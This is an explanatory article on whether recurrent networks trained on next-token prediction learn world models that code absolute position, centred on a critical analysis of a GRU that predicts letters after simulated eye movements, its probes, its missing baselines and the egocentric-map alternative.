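# Do recurrent networks trained on next-token prediction learn world models with absolute positions, and how can one tell?

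## Next-token prediction, world models and relative movement

Next-token prediction is the task of guessing the next symbol of a sequence from the symbols before it. The symbols, or tokens, may be words, letters, moves in a board game or steps of a walk. Developers pretrain large language models on this task. Researchers also train much smaller networks on it, using data they have generated themselves, to study what the networks learn internally. Space is a convenient subject for these experiments because a researcher can give a network only relative movements ("two to the right, one up"), with no coordinates, and still know the location after each step. The researcher can then test whether the network's internal activity tracks that location, even though the network was trained only to predict the next token.

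The question is part of a wider dispute about whether a network that predicts well is superficially mimicking its training data or building a "world model" of the process that generated the data. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, report heated conversations on the subject in which it was unclear what people were arguing about. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) also says that the term has no precise definition. It is therefore important to define the terms first.

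### The task and the networks that perform it

At each step the network spreads a total probability of 1 over all possible tokens. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the share it gave to the token that actually came next. This penalty is the cross-entropy loss, or log loss. For a sequence of n tokens, Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, write the average as

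L = −(1/n) Σ log q(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where q is the probability that the network assigns to token xᵢ given everything before it; training lowers the mean of L over all sequences in the data. If four tokens are possible and the network gives each of them 1/4, it pays log 4, about 1.39, per token. Giving the right token 1/2 brings the cost down to about 0.69. The single-token probabilities multiply to the probability of the whole sequence, so, computing cost aside, the best next-token predictor is also the best model of whole sequences.

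A recurrent network reads the sequence one token at a time and carries the past in a hidden state, a vector of fixed size:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the current input and f is a function with learned weights. The network cannot access earlier tokens, so h must store any information needed later. The two common kinds of recurrent network, the GRU (gated recurrent unit) and the LSTM (long short-term memory), add learned gates that regulate how much of the old state persists at each step. A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, instead computes its activations at each step from those of all steps so far. It could in principle work out where a walk has led by adding up all the moves afresh each time, whereas a recurrent network has to keep some running record.

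The loss at each step depends only on the prediction of the next token, so it isn't obvious why a network would keep information that is useful only later. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) identifies two ways this happens in transformers. Later predictions use earlier activations, so the training signal from later errors also shapes those activations. The network also applies the same weights at every step, so a feature that is useful at one point in the sequence appears at others too. When the researchers blocked both routes in two toy tasks, the features that were not useful for the next token were weakest. Recurrent networks have comparable routes, since each hidden state affects all later ones through the same weights.

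### Where the idea comes from

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind carries "small-scale models" of reality and uses them to anticipate events. Much of the neural network version of this idea comes from Elman (1990), *Finding Structure in Time*. Elman gave a network a memory by feeding its hidden activity back to it as extra input at the next step. He trained it to predict the next word in a stream of 27,534 words, made up of 10,000 short sentences with a vocabulary of 29. The input codes for the words carried no information about grammar or meaning. After six passes through the stream, the average hidden activity for each word fell into groups, with verbs separate from nouns and animate nouns separate from inanimate ones. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, had used an early version of the same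 design on strings from a small artificial grammar. The grammar is like a set of stations joined by lettered arrows, and each string records a path through them. The network's hidden activity encoded prediction-relevant information about the entire path.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, applied the idea to agents that act, and presented their paper as a distillation of work going back to 1990. Their recurrent network received a compressed video frame and the action just taken, and predicted the next compressed frame. A very small controller then steered a simulated racing car. The controller averaged 632 points when it saw only the current frame and 906 when it also received the recurrent network's hidden state. The task counts as solved at 900. More recently, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) suggests that next-token prediction over sufficiently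 diverse data "may implicitly learn" models of actions and dynamics, and cites networks trained on the board game Othello as evidence.

### A walker who calls out only the moves

A person walks on a large square grid and calls out each step as "left", "right", "up" or "down". A listener who cannot see the grid has to guess the next word. The listener knows that the walker will be back at the start after exactly 20 steps.

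One way to guess the next word is from surface statistics, the regularities among the words, such as how often each occurs and which tends to follow which. Suppose that 18 words have gone by and the last four were "right, right, up, left". If the walker is now one square to the right of the start and one above it, the two remaining words must be "left" and "down" in some order, so the best guess gives each a probability of 1/2. But another walk can end in the same four words and leave the walker one square to the *left* of the start and one above it, in which case the remaining words are "right" and "down". Statistics of the last few words can't distinguish these cases, but a listener can do so by keeping track of the walker's location. That running location is a world model of a very small world, meaning an internal state that represents the situation behind the sequence, changes as the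 situation changes, and is used to predict the next word.

The survey *World Models* (2026) uses the term more strictly, for a predictive model of how an environment evolves and how that evolution depends on an agent's actions, though it adds that such a model need keep only what prediction and control require. Li and colleagues do not require a network to simulate the results of actions, but they do require a simple function that maps the network's internal activity to a simplified state of the world. They also decline to infer a world model from good performance, because a program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences. The same caution applies to the main theorem of Cao and Vempala, which covers a network's output but not its hidden state. It states that minimising next-token loss in a recurrent network of suitable size yields, with high probability,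 output that no test of bounded size can distinguish from the training data over a window of k tokens.

The arithmetic of the walk is simple. Each word is a displacement, a relative movement with a direction and a distance but no starting point. "Right" is (1, 0), "left" is (−1, 0), "up" is (0, 1) and "down" is (0, −1). The walk "right, right, up, left" adds up to

(1, 0) + (1, 0) + (0, 1) + (−1, 0) = (1, 1)

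Path integration means working out the current position by adding up all displacements since the start. The result, (1, 1), is the walker's absolute position. "Absolute" always means relative to an origin that stays fixed throughout the sequence, here the starting square. If the walker had started ten squares further east, the same four words would still give (1, 1).

A listener could instead keep an egocentric map, which records where things are relative to the walker. Every entry in it has to shift after every movement, whereas coordinates measured from the start stay fixed. For example, if the walker passes a lamp at the start and a bench after the second step, the lamp stays at (0, 0) and the bench at (2, 0) in coordinates from the start.

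| Word | Walker, measured from the start | Lamp, measured from the walker | Bench, measured from the walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | not yet seen |
| right | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | not yet seen |
| right | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| up | (2, 1) | (−2, −1) | (0, −1) |
| left | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) |

Both records support the same predictions, and both discard most of what the walker said without making those predictions worse. The 256 possible walks of four words end on only 25 different squares, and 24 of those walks end at (1, 1). If the walk must return after 20 steps, knowing which of the 24 the walker took doesn't help predict the rest. Position and step number together are therefore a sufficient statistic, a summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does.

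### Two ways to train on movements

In some experiments, the network predicts the moves, as in the listener's game. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) trains networks, including transformers, GRUs and LSTMs, to read strings of the four moves and predict the next one. Knowing the walker's position helps here only because a fixed endpoint or obstacles restrict the walk. If the walker chose among the four moves with equal probability at every step, the best possible loss would be log 4 per step, and tracking position perfectly would not lower it.

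Other experiments give the network the move and train it to predict only the observation at the destination. In *Path Integration and Object-Location Binding Emerge in an Action-Conditioned Predictive Sequence Network*, Ventura, Bosch and colleagues (2026) trained a GRU that receives the current letter and the displacement to another letter, and predicts which letter is there. Ha and Schmidhuber's frame predictor has the same form, since it is also given the actions. Position is useful in these tasks because things stay where they are, so a network that returns to a place can predict what it will find if it has stored the item together with its location. Storing items this way, so that the position retrieves the item, is called binding, and the listener's game does not require it.

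A result from one of these set-ups does not necessarily apply to the other, because the network uses position differently in each. When the moves are the tokens, position affects the output by changing the probabilities of four words. A network that is supplied with the moves instead uses position as an address in a memory, which it has to fill anew for each scene.

### Reading a position out of a network

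Researchers can't read a location directly from the numbers in a hidden state, so they train a probe, a classifier or regression that estimates the walker's position from the network's activations. They fit the probe on some walks and test it on others, without changing the network. The probe must be simple, and is usually linear, because a powerful one could work out the position itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

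Even a simple probe can succeed without the network's memory, because the current input may already reveal the position. In a room eight metres wide, a six-metre step to the right can only end in the right-hand quarter. The input-only baseline checks for this by measuring the accuracy a probe reaches from the current input alone. Li and colleagues include a similar comparison in their definition, calling a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function can read it directly from the network's input. This rule needs care when applied to positions, because an absolute position is a sum of displacements, and a linear probe given the *entire* sequence of moves would recover it perfectly without the network. To test what a recurrent network carries forward, the comparison must therefore use only the current step's input.

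The other standard control is the untrained-network baseline, the accuracy of the same probe on a network of the same design with random weights. A random recurrent network still mixes each input into its state, so the state holds a scrambled trace of earlier inputs. *Analyzing analytical methods* (2020) notes that researchers have decoded substantial information from untrained recurrent networks, and that echo state networks rely on this effect. Since a position is a sum of past inputs, a probe may well be able to decode part of it from this trace, especially early in a walk. A footnote in Elman's paper credits Tony Plate with a related observation, that averaging hidden activity over contexts could produce word clusters "even without learning".

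Recent work shows how much the control can matter. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a molecule-building network and an untrained copy of it for chemical properties. The copy came within 0.036 of the trained network on every property, and on drug-likeness the scores were 0.581 and 0.586. Only the trained network could build good molecules, so training had clearly changed it, but these probes did not detect the change. In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026), the trained model kept an advantage when the two controls were combined. The probes had to identify which of a language model's calls to outside software depended on which earlier ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The step numbers of the calls alone gave 0.792. Adding activations from a random-weight copy of the model lowered this to 0.738,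 and using the trained model's activations instead gave a score 0.131 higher than that. Reporting only the high accuracy would have credited the model with much that the order of the calls already provided. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) concludes more generally that accuracy alone does not reflect what a representation encodes.

Good controls still don't show whether the network uses the information. Researchers can test this with an intervention, in which they change the activations and check whether the predictions change as the hypothesis requires. The classic case, which Li and colleagues discuss, is a recurrent network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked the sentiment of the text. The network wrote negative continuations when the experimenters held that neuron at zero, and positive ones when they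 held it at one. For the walker with two steps left, the equivalent would be to replace the state for (1, 1) with the state for (−1, 1) and see whether the prediction changes from "left or down" to "right or down". A negative result would be harder to interpret because, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out, removing one pathway can leave behaviour unchanged when a redundant one compensates.

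### Three claims about position

The claim that a network "has learned where it is" can mean any of three things. The weakest is that position is *decodable*, meaning that a simple probe recovers it from the network's activations more accurately than from the current input or from an untrained network. A stronger claim is that the network *uses* position to make its predictions. Decodability doesn't establish this, because a hidden state can contain information that has no effect on the output. The evidence for use comes from interventions and, indirectly, from correct predictions that would be hard to make without using position.

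The further claim that the network codes position *from a fixed origin* is hard to establish. A probe that returns (1, 1) after "right, right, up, left" is consistent with a running total from the start, but also with an egocentric map that includes the starting point. In that map the lamp's entry is (−1, −1), which is the walker's position with the signs reversed, and a linear probe can reverse signs. Accurate prediction doesn't distinguish the two either, since a network could predict perfectly from either record. With a fixed origin, the bench stays at (2, 0) for the rest of the walk, whereas in an egocentric map its entry changes with every step. Evidence about the origin therefore has to come from how the network stores places the walker has already left, not from how accurately a probe decodes the current position.

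## A recurrent network that predicts letters after simulated eye movements

Ventura and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a task that it can do well only by remembering places it has already visited. The network reads letters scattered over a square, one at a time. With each letter, it receives the displacement to another letter, which it has to predict. The displacements imitate saccades, the quick eye movements between points of interest. The task is a simplified version of one in *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (Thorat, Doerig and colleagues, 2025), where a larger network processes photographs.

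Ventura and colleagues, based at Osnabrück University in Germany, left out the visual content of photographs to make the network's internal mechanisms easier to examine. They released the paper as a preprint and also published it in conference proceedings. The title and abstract in the proceedings record are identical to those in the second version of the preprint.

### The scenes and the jumps

Each scene contains four to six of the 26 letters of the alphabet, placed at random at least 0.25 apart in a square with coordinates from −4 to 4 on each axis. One letter is at the centre, where every sequence starts. At each step, a program picks one of the other letters at random. The network receives the letter at the current location and the displacement to the chosen one, but never any coordinates. It outputs a probability for each of the 26 letters. The correct answer is the chosen letter, which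 is also the next input letter.

Suppose the network starts at an "m" and the program picks a "c" two units to the right and one unit up. The network receives "m" and (2, 1), and the correct prediction is "c". On this first visit, the network can't do better than give every letter a probability of 1/26, because any letter can occupy any position. If a later jump from any direction leads back to the same place, the "c" becomes predictable.

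Photographs tend to have sky above and road below, so a network could predict part of a photograph from such regularities without remembering anything about that particular one. The letter scenes have no such regularities. A letter can also occur more than once in a scene, so the network can't rely on it to identify its place. If the program draws letters uniformly, 46% of six-letter scenes contain a repeated letter.

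### The network and its training

The current letter enters the network as 26 numbers, a 1 for that letter and 0 for the others. The jump adds two more. A linear layer turns these 28 numbers into 512, which feed three GRU layers, each with a hidden state of 512 numbers. Another layer of 512 units and a linear readout then produce the scores for the 26 letters. The network can therefore store information about a scene only in the 3 × 512 = 1,536 numbers of its hidden states.

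Ventura and colleagues trained the network with the cross-entropy loss on 40,960 batches of 200 scenes. Each scene supplied one sequence of 100 steps, for a total of about 8.2 million scenes and 819 million predictions. A program generated the scenes during training, and because their coordinates are continuous, practically no scene occurred twice. Memorising scenes in the weights would therefore have been useless, so the weights had to encode a procedure for recording the contents of any new scene in the hidden state.

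After training, the researchers froze the weights and tested the network on 500 new scenes. Its predictions became more accurate as each sequence went on, and accuracy peaked within 35 steps. Researchers call improvement without weight changes "in-context learning", a term from work on large language models, which can pick up a new task from examples in their input.

### A symbolic algorithm for the task

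To have something definite to look for inside the network, Ventura and colleagues wrote down a short algorithm that would solve the task. It uses a dictionary D, a table that returns a letter when given a position, and a running position p. In slightly condensed form:

```
1  D is empty; p = (0, 0)
2  at each step, read the current letter X and the jump A
3      store X in D under position p
4      replace p with p + A
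5      if D has an entry at p, predict that letter
6      otherwise, predict a letter at random
```

Line 3 is binding, line 4 is path integration, and line 5 retrieves a letter by its position. The actual scenes have at least four letters, but three are enough to show how the algorithm works. In this example, "m" is at (0, 0), "c" is at (2, 1) and "f" is at (−1, 3), and the jumps go from "m" to "c", "f", "m", "f" and finally "c".

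| Step | Letter read | Stored in D (line 3) | Jump | New p (line 4) | Prediction (lines 5 and 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | m | m at (0, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | no entry, random guess |
| 2 | c | c at (2, 1) | (−3, 2) | (−1, 3) | no entry, random guess |
| 3 | f | f at (−1, 3) | (1, −3) | (0, 0) | m |
| 4 | m | m at (0, 0), as before | (−1, 3) | (−1, 3) | f |
| 5 | f | f at (−1, 3), as before | (3, −2) | (2, 1) | c |

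The first two predictions must be guesses because the algorithm has not yet visited "c" or "f". From the third step on, every prediction is right, although the sequence never repeats a jump. The algorithm has not made the jump from "f" to "m" before, but the jumps add up to (0, 0), where it has stored "m".

Line 5 checks for an exact match between positions, which a network that computes approximate sums can't rely on. Two letters may be only 0.25 units apart, so to distinguish them reliably, the network has to keep its position estimate accurate to about 0.125 units over as many as 100 jumps in a square eight units wide.

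### The alternative: a cache of transitions

A network could also predict letters without using positions, by storing each transition it has encountered as a triple of the first letter, the jump and the second letter. After the first step in the table, this "transition cache" would contain the triple ("m", (2, 1), "c"). If the network was at "m" again and received the jump (2, 1), it would look up the triple and predict "c".

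Ventura and colleagues give two reasons for preferring the dictionary. The first is that it takes less memory. A scene with N letters needs N entries in the dictionary but N(N − 1) transitions in the cache, one for each ordered pair of letters. With six letters, that means 6 entries against 30 transitions. This doesn't show that the network learned a dictionary, because the scenes never have more than six letters, and a hidden state of 1,536 numbers might well have room for 30 transitions.

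The second reason is that the dictionary can predict the letter after a jump that the network has never made in that scene, while the cache can't. In the table, the cache would have failed on all five predictions, because all five transitions were new. The dictionary failed only on the two first visits.

How quickly accuracy rises can therefore help distinguish the symbolic algorithm from a transition cache. In a six-letter scene with uniformly random jumps, the chance that the next jump leads to an unvisited letter is (4/5)ⁿ after n jumps, so the symbolic algorithm would be right about 89% of the time after ten jumps and 99% after twenty. A transition cache would fill up much more slowly, with roughly 30% of the transitions it encountered still new after 35 jumps. By the end of a 100-step sequence, that share would have fallen to about 3%, and high accuracy late in an ordinary sequence would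 no longer distinguish the two.

The researchers therefore withheld some jumps until after the first 100 steps of a sequence. The network predicted the right letter in 99.2% of cases across 500 scenes. A cache would have no entry for these jumps, and even if it guessed only among the other five letters of a six-letter scene, it would be right only about 20% of the time. The test also ran past the 100 steps of the training sequences, so the network remembered the scene for at least slightly longer than training had required.

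Ventura and colleagues take this result as a sign that the network encodes the letters' absolute positions. The result is strong evidence against the cache as they define it, which stores each transition separately and never combines them. But an egocentric map would also pass this test.

### Decoding letters and positions

The researchers then looked for the components of the algorithm in the network's activations. They used a fixed arrangement of six letters, with five at the corners of a regular pentagon and one at its centre, 3 units from each corner. They generated 500 scenes with this arrangement and recorded the activity of every layer from step 35 to step 100, by which time the network had learned the scene.

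Their probes were support vector machines, classifiers that place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples of each. The researchers split the data into five parts and tested the probes on each part after fitting them on the other four. One probe predicted which of the 26 letters was present, and another predicted which of the six positions in the pentagon was. Both made predictions for the current step (t) and the next two (t + 1 and t + 2).

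The last of these, t + 2, served as the baseline. At step t the network has received the jump to the next letter but not the one after it, so its activity can't show where it will be at t + 2. In every layer, the probes scored 20% for both letters and positions at that step. Each jump must lead to one of the other five letters, so a random guess among them gets the position right 20% of the time. A random guess among all 26 letters would be right only about 4% of the time, so the 20% score for letters suggests that the activity already contains information about which letters are in the scene.

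The probes decoded both the current position (t) and the next one (t + 1) perfectly from the first layer. Accuracy fell slightly in deeper layers, more for the current position than for the next. The probes decoded the current letter with high accuracy from all layers, as expected, since the network receives it as input. Accuracy for the next letter improved from layer to layer. This order, with the next position decodable before the next letter, fits the algorithm, which updates the position first and then uses it to retrieve a letter.

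Ventura and colleagues conclude that the network integrates its jumps, because its activity separates the absolute positions although it receives only displacements. However, the t + 2 score is not an input-only baseline, and in this arrangement the 30 possible jumps all differ, so the current jump alone identifies both where it starts and where it ends.

### Testing whether letters are bound to positions

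A network could represent a letter and a position at the same time without connecting them. To look for such a connection, or binding, the researchers trained a third probe to identify the letter and position together, as one of 26 × 6 = 156 combinations. They compared its accuracy with the product of the two separate accuracies. If one probe identifies the letter 90% of the time, another identifies the position 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, both will be right 72% of the time. The researchers treat a joint accuracy above that product as a sign that the activity contains something specific to the combination. The comparison assumes that the errors are independent, and it can't detect binding when both separate accuracies are 100%, because the joint accuracy can't be higher.

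Joint accuracy exceeded the product in the first two layers for the next step and in layer 2 for the current step. Both results were significant at p < 0.001.

The researchers also tested whether *any* letter and position would show this advantage. They paired the current position with the next letter, and the current letter with the next position. The network represents all four items, but the algorithm does not need to bind a letter to a position it does not occupy. Joint accuracy for these mismatched pairs was at most slightly above the product and sometimes below it. The advantage was thus largely specific to letters paired with their own positions, as expected if the network binds them.

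To check that the findings did not depend on one training run, the team repeated the work with two more random initialisations and with a three-layer LSTM that had a matching number of parameters. They report that the results held qualitatively in each case, but the LSTM's binding results are less uniform than this suggests. For the next step, joint accuracy exceeded the product in all layers, and matched pairs had a significant advantage over mismatched ones in layer L2. For the current step, joint accuracy significantly exceeded the product in L2, while the advantage for matched pairs was significant in L0 and L1. The team concludes only that other architectures may plausibly solve the task with similar components.

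### Replacing and adding letters

In further experiments, Ventura and colleagues changed the scene while the network was reading it. They call these interventional analyses, but they altered the network's input, not its activations. The experiments therefore test how the scene memory behaves, but do not show which activations the network uses to make its predictions.

In the first experiment, the researchers replaced one letter in a six-letter scene at step 35, when accuracy had levelled off, and let the sequence continue. If a "w" replaced the "c" at (2, 1), the symbolic algorithm would wrongly predict "c" on its next visit, read the "w", overwrite the entry and predict correctly from then on. The network adapted much more slowly. Its accuracy at the changed position rose only gradually over 500 test scenes, while its accuracy at the other positions did not change.

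The old association seems to have slowed the network down by competing with the new one until repeated exposure overcame it. Between steps 35 and 65, the most common error at the changed position was predicting the old letter. The network would have visited that position about five times in this period, since it visits each of the six letters about once every six steps. After 180 steps, this error had become significantly less common.

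Ventura and colleagues infer that the memory is more complex than a simple dictionary, in which a new letter would immediately replace the old one. They relate the persistence of the old letter to a long-standing finding that old and new associations interfere with each other in neural networks. The training data may also have contributed, since letters never changed within a training scene and so training never required the network to overwrite them quickly.

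Adding a letter was easier for the network than replacing one. The researchers started with five letters and introduced a sixth, in a new place, at step 35. Accuracy on the new letter peaked after about 50 steps, or roughly eight visits. When they introduced the letter at step 100 instead, the network again needed about 50 steps to predict it with high accuracy. They conclude that the memory doesn't become less plastic as a sequence goes on. But the memory is less efficient than the algorithm, which needs to see a letter only once.

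### A letter confined to one position in training

The remaining experiment addresses a different concern, that the network might have learned a separate response for each combination of a letter and a region rather than a general way of attaching any letter to any position. This is possible because every letter appears all over the square during ordinary training.

To test this, Ventura and colleagues modified the training set so that the letter "k" appeared only at (1, 1), which the paper places in the lower-right quadrant. No other letter appeared at that point or within 0.25 of it. They then tested the network on 500 six-letter scenes in which the "k" was in one of the other three quadrants and a different letter was at (1, 1).

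The network learned to predict "k" in its new positions and the other letter at (1, 1). This is evidence against a memory that can store each letter only where it appeared in training. The paper calls the result out-of-distribution binding and claims that the network can bind known letters to known positions in arbitrary combinations. Training had included "k" and the other quadrants many times, and only their combination was new. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with positions outside the square.

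### The authors' conclusion

Ventura and colleagues summarise their findings as two "core ingredients". The network "represents absolute position despite receiving only relative displacements", which they consider consistent with path integration, and it binds each letter to its absolute position. They compare the result to an internal record of the form "this label is at this position", which the network can use when it receives a jump. In their view, training a network to predict the consequences of its movements can therefore produce a structured model of the world it observes.

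They acknowledge that mechanisms other than path integration and binding could, in principle, solve the task. They argue mainly against two alternatives. They reject the transition cache because of the withheld jumps, and the experiment with "k" counts against explanations that tie each letter to the places where it appeared in training. They also leave open how the recurrent network carries out path integration and binding. The symbolic algorithm describes what the network may be computing, but the slow replacement of letters shows that the network's memory does not work exactly like the algorithm's.

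## Whether the letter-predicting network codes absolute position

Ventura and colleagues base their claim about absolute position on the probes' perfect decoding of positions in the pentagon and the network's 99.2% accuracy on withheld jumps. Their evidence for binding is that the joint probe's accuracy was higher than the product of the two separate accuracies. Each of these results can also be explained without the component it is meant to reveal. The counting argument, the proofs and most of the tests proposed below come from an independent analysis of the experiment, not from the paper.

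### What the current jump gives away

In the pentagon, the jump that the network receives is enough to identify both where it starts and where it ends. Six points give 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs, and the jumps between them come in three lengths. With one corner pointing straight up and angles measured anticlockwise from the right, they are:

| Jump | Length | Number of jumps | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|
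| Between the centre and a corner | 3 | 10 | 18°, 54°, 90° and so on, every 36° |
| Between neighbouring corners | 2 × 3 × sin 36° = 3.53 | 10 | 0°, 36°, 72° and so on, every 36° |
| Between corners two apart | 2 × 3 × sin 72° = 5.71 | 10 | 0°, 36°, 72° and so on, every 36° |

Within each length, the ten directions all differ, so no two of the 30 jumps are the same. A lookup table with 30 rows, one for each jump, could give the current and next positions without any memory of the sequence. The arrangement was the same in all 500 test scenes, so one table would work for all of them. In ordinary scenes, where the letters are in random places, the same jump can start almost anywhere, so it reveals much less about position.

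A linear probe couldn't apply this table to the two raw numbers of the jump, because the jumps that end at one corner interleave with those that end at the next. But the probes use hundreds of activations, each a nonlinear function of the input and the previous state. Flat boundaries can usually separate 30 points in a space of 512 dimensions, no matter how the points are grouped. The activations also vary with the current letter and the history, so an untrained network might not allow perfect decoding. Running the same probes on one would show whether it does.

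The paper reports neither an input-only baseline nor an untrained-network baseline. Its comparison with step t + 2 is a sensible check for errors in the analysis, but it doesn't measure how much the current input reveals about steps t and t + 1. The slight fall in accuracy in the deeper layers doesn't show this either, since the first layer is also the closest to the input. Ventura and colleagues name a public code repository for reproducing their results, which should make both baselines easy to add.

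### A grid as a better test scene

For any fixed arrangement, a short calculation gives the highest accuracy that a probe could reach from the current jump alone. With random jumps, all ordered pairs of positions are equally common in the long run. If four pairs share the same jump, the best guess is right for one of the four. Every distinct jump therefore contributes exactly one correctly identified pair, and

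best input-only accuracy = number of distinct jumps / number of ordered pairs

For the pentagon with its centre, this is 30/30, or 100%. A probe can't score above that, so no result in the pentagon could have demonstrated memory.

A better test would use six letters on a grid of two rows and three columns. The columns could be at x = −2, 0 and 2 and the rows at y = 0 and 2, so that one letter is at the centre of the square, where every sequence starts. There are again 30 ordered pairs, but many share a jump. For example, the jump one column to the right can start from four positions. A jump can change the column by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 and the row by −1, 0 or 1, which gives 14 combinations, excluding the one that stays in place. The best input-only accuracy is therefore 14/30, or 46.7%, compared with 16.7% for a blind guess among the six positions. A probe that scored well above 46.7% would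 have to be using information the network had kept from earlier steps.

That could still be something much simpler than a running total. A network that remembers only its last few jumps can often infer its position, because a long path fits into a small grid in only a few ways. Two consecutive jumps to the right, for instance, must end in the right-hand column, which leaves only the row uncertain. Counting the ways a path fits also gives the highest possible accuracy for a probe that sees only the last few jumps, including the current one.

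| Jumps available | Possible paths | Paths with different jumps | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 14 | 46.7% |
| 2 | 150 | 104 | 69.3% |
| 3 | 750 | 620 | 82.7% |
| 4 | 3,750 | 3,380 | 90.1% |

A probe could thus reach 90% on the grid even if the network forgets everything older than four jumps. This is plausible, because even an untrained recurrent network keeps a fading trace of recent inputs. A score of 90% would need to be compared with the score of a probe trained directly on the last four jumps, and with the scores of probes trained on longer windows.

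Choosing suitable test sequences can remove most of this difficulty. Suppose a sequence first moves around the grid and then goes back and forth between two neighbouring positions in the same row for ten jumps. Those ten jumps could have happened in four places, so the position can be inferred from them alone with at most 25% accuracy, and adding more back-and-forth jumps wouldn't raise this. A running total of all the jumps in the sequence would still give the right position.

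The network could also find its position from the letters. By step 35, it has learned the scene, so it could locate itself from a letter that occurs only once. It could use such letters to correct errors in its running total, or use them instead of keeping one. Either way it would need a spatial memory, but only keeping the running total is path integration. Repeating the back-and-forth test in a scene with the same letter in both places, and in several other places, would distinguish keeping a running total from relying on the letters.

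None of this rules out spatial memory. The letters were in new places in every scene, so the current letter and jump alone couldn't have produced 99.2% accuracy on withheld jumps. The network's predictions are much better evidence that it remembers the scene than the pentagon probes are. It is still unclear what form that memory takes.

### Two records with identical predictions

The algorithm that Ventura and colleagues propose stores each letter's position, xᵢ, and tracks the current position, p. When the network receives a jump, a, the algorithm predicts the letter whose stored position is p + a.

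An egocentric map stores each letter's relative position, rᵢ = xᵢ − p, instead. It predicts the letter for which rᵢ = a. This is always the same letter, because xᵢ = p + a exactly when xᵢ − p = a. After the jump, the current position is p + a, so the new relative position of each letter is

xᵢ − (p + a) = rᵢ − a

The map must therefore subtract a from every entry. It then stores the next letter it reads at (0, 0), which matches storing that letter at p in the other record. The two records agree at the start and every step preserves the agreement, so their predictions are identical throughout the sequence.

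The earlier example scene, with "m" at (0, 0), "c" at (2, 1) and "f" at (−1, 3), illustrates the egocentric map.

| Step | Letter read | Entries, measured from the current location | Jump | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | m | m (0, 0) | (2, 1) | no entry, random guess |
| 2 | c | c (0, 0), m (−2, −1) | (−3, 2) | no entry, random guess |
| 3 | f | f (0, 0), c (3, −2), m (1, −3) | (1, −3) | m |
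| 4 | m | m (0, 0), c (2, 1), f (−1, 3) | (−1, 3) | f |
| 5 | f | f (0, 0), c (3, −2), m (1, −3) | (3, −2) | c |

The dictionary makes these predictions, including the two initial guesses. As long as both records work without error, no accuracy test can distinguish them, however many jumps the experimenters withhold.

Even on the grid, better probes of the current position wouldn't show whether the network codes absolute position either. An egocentric map of a familiar arrangement reveals the current position, because the other five letters are arranged differently around the network at each of the six places. If there are letters to both its left and its right, for example, the network must be in the middle column. The grid would rule out the current jump as the explanation for accurate decoding, but not an egocentric map.

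Correct predictions do establish a consistent layout of the letters. If the network has learned the right displacement dᵢⱼ from every letter i to every letter j, then dᵢⱼ + dⱼₖ = dᵢₖ. We can then give each letter i a coordinate xᵢ such that dᵢⱼ = xⱼ − xᵢ. Adding the same constant to every coordinate leaves these differences unchanged, so the displacements determine the layout but not its origin.

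### Why a network might use the egocentric map

In a symbolic program, the dictionary is simpler than an egocentric map with six letters because each jump updates one position instead of six. It need not be faster in a recurrent network, which recomputes its whole hidden state at every step.

Some models of memory in the brain work in a similar way. In *A tale of two algorithms*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2025) describe two memory systems that support flexible recall. They associate episodic memory with the hippocampus and working memory with the prefrontal cortex. Their mathematical theory relates storing memories in synapses, the connections between neurons, to storing them in neural activity. They describe working memory, the activity-based system, as a set of controllable "activity slots", each a separate subspace of the possible patterns of activity. The letter-predicting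 network resembles working memory because its weights are frozen, so it can hold a new scene only in its activity.

*Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* distinguishes slots with fixed meanings (the first, second and third items of a plan) from slots with relative meanings (past, present and future items). It models planning with fixed slots but notes that relative slots make execution very efficient. The contents move from slot to slot so that the current item is always in the same one, and a single set of readout weights is enough. This arrangement would also help in the letter task. If the network shifted its whole map by the jump, the letter to predict would always be at (0, 0), where a fixed readout could find it. The paper also cites recordings that suggest the prefrontal cortex uses fixed slots while planning and passes contents between slots during execution, so the two formats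 can exist in one system.

The task doesn't determine which format a network learns. Wang, Fusi and Stachenfeld (2025), in *Brain-like Slot Representation for Sequence Working Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained standard recurrent networks to remember a sequence of items and recall them in order. Some of the networks kept each item in a fixed slot, while others stored the items in subspaces that changed over time. The networks with fixed slots generalised to sequences of new lengths, but the others made errors in the order of items. The three training runs of the letter-predicting network could therefore have learned different formats, so a test of the reference frame would have to cover each run.

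Giving a network an explicit origin doesn't make its predictions depend on that origin. In *MapFormers*, Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) built transformers that navigate a grid by adding up movements. The models learn by next-token prediction on sequences of alternating moves and observations, without being told which tokens are moves. *MapFormers* defines every position as the result of a series of actions, absolute if the series begins at the origin and relative otherwise.

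Rambaud and colleagues made two versions, one with absolute and one with relative position codes. The absolute version learns a vector p₀ for the origin and rotates it by an angle θ that accumulates with every move. To compare the places it occupied at steps i and j, it multiplies the two rotated vectors:

(R(θᵢ) p₀)ᵀ (R(θⱼ) p₀) = p₀ᵀ R(θⱼ − θᵢ) p₀

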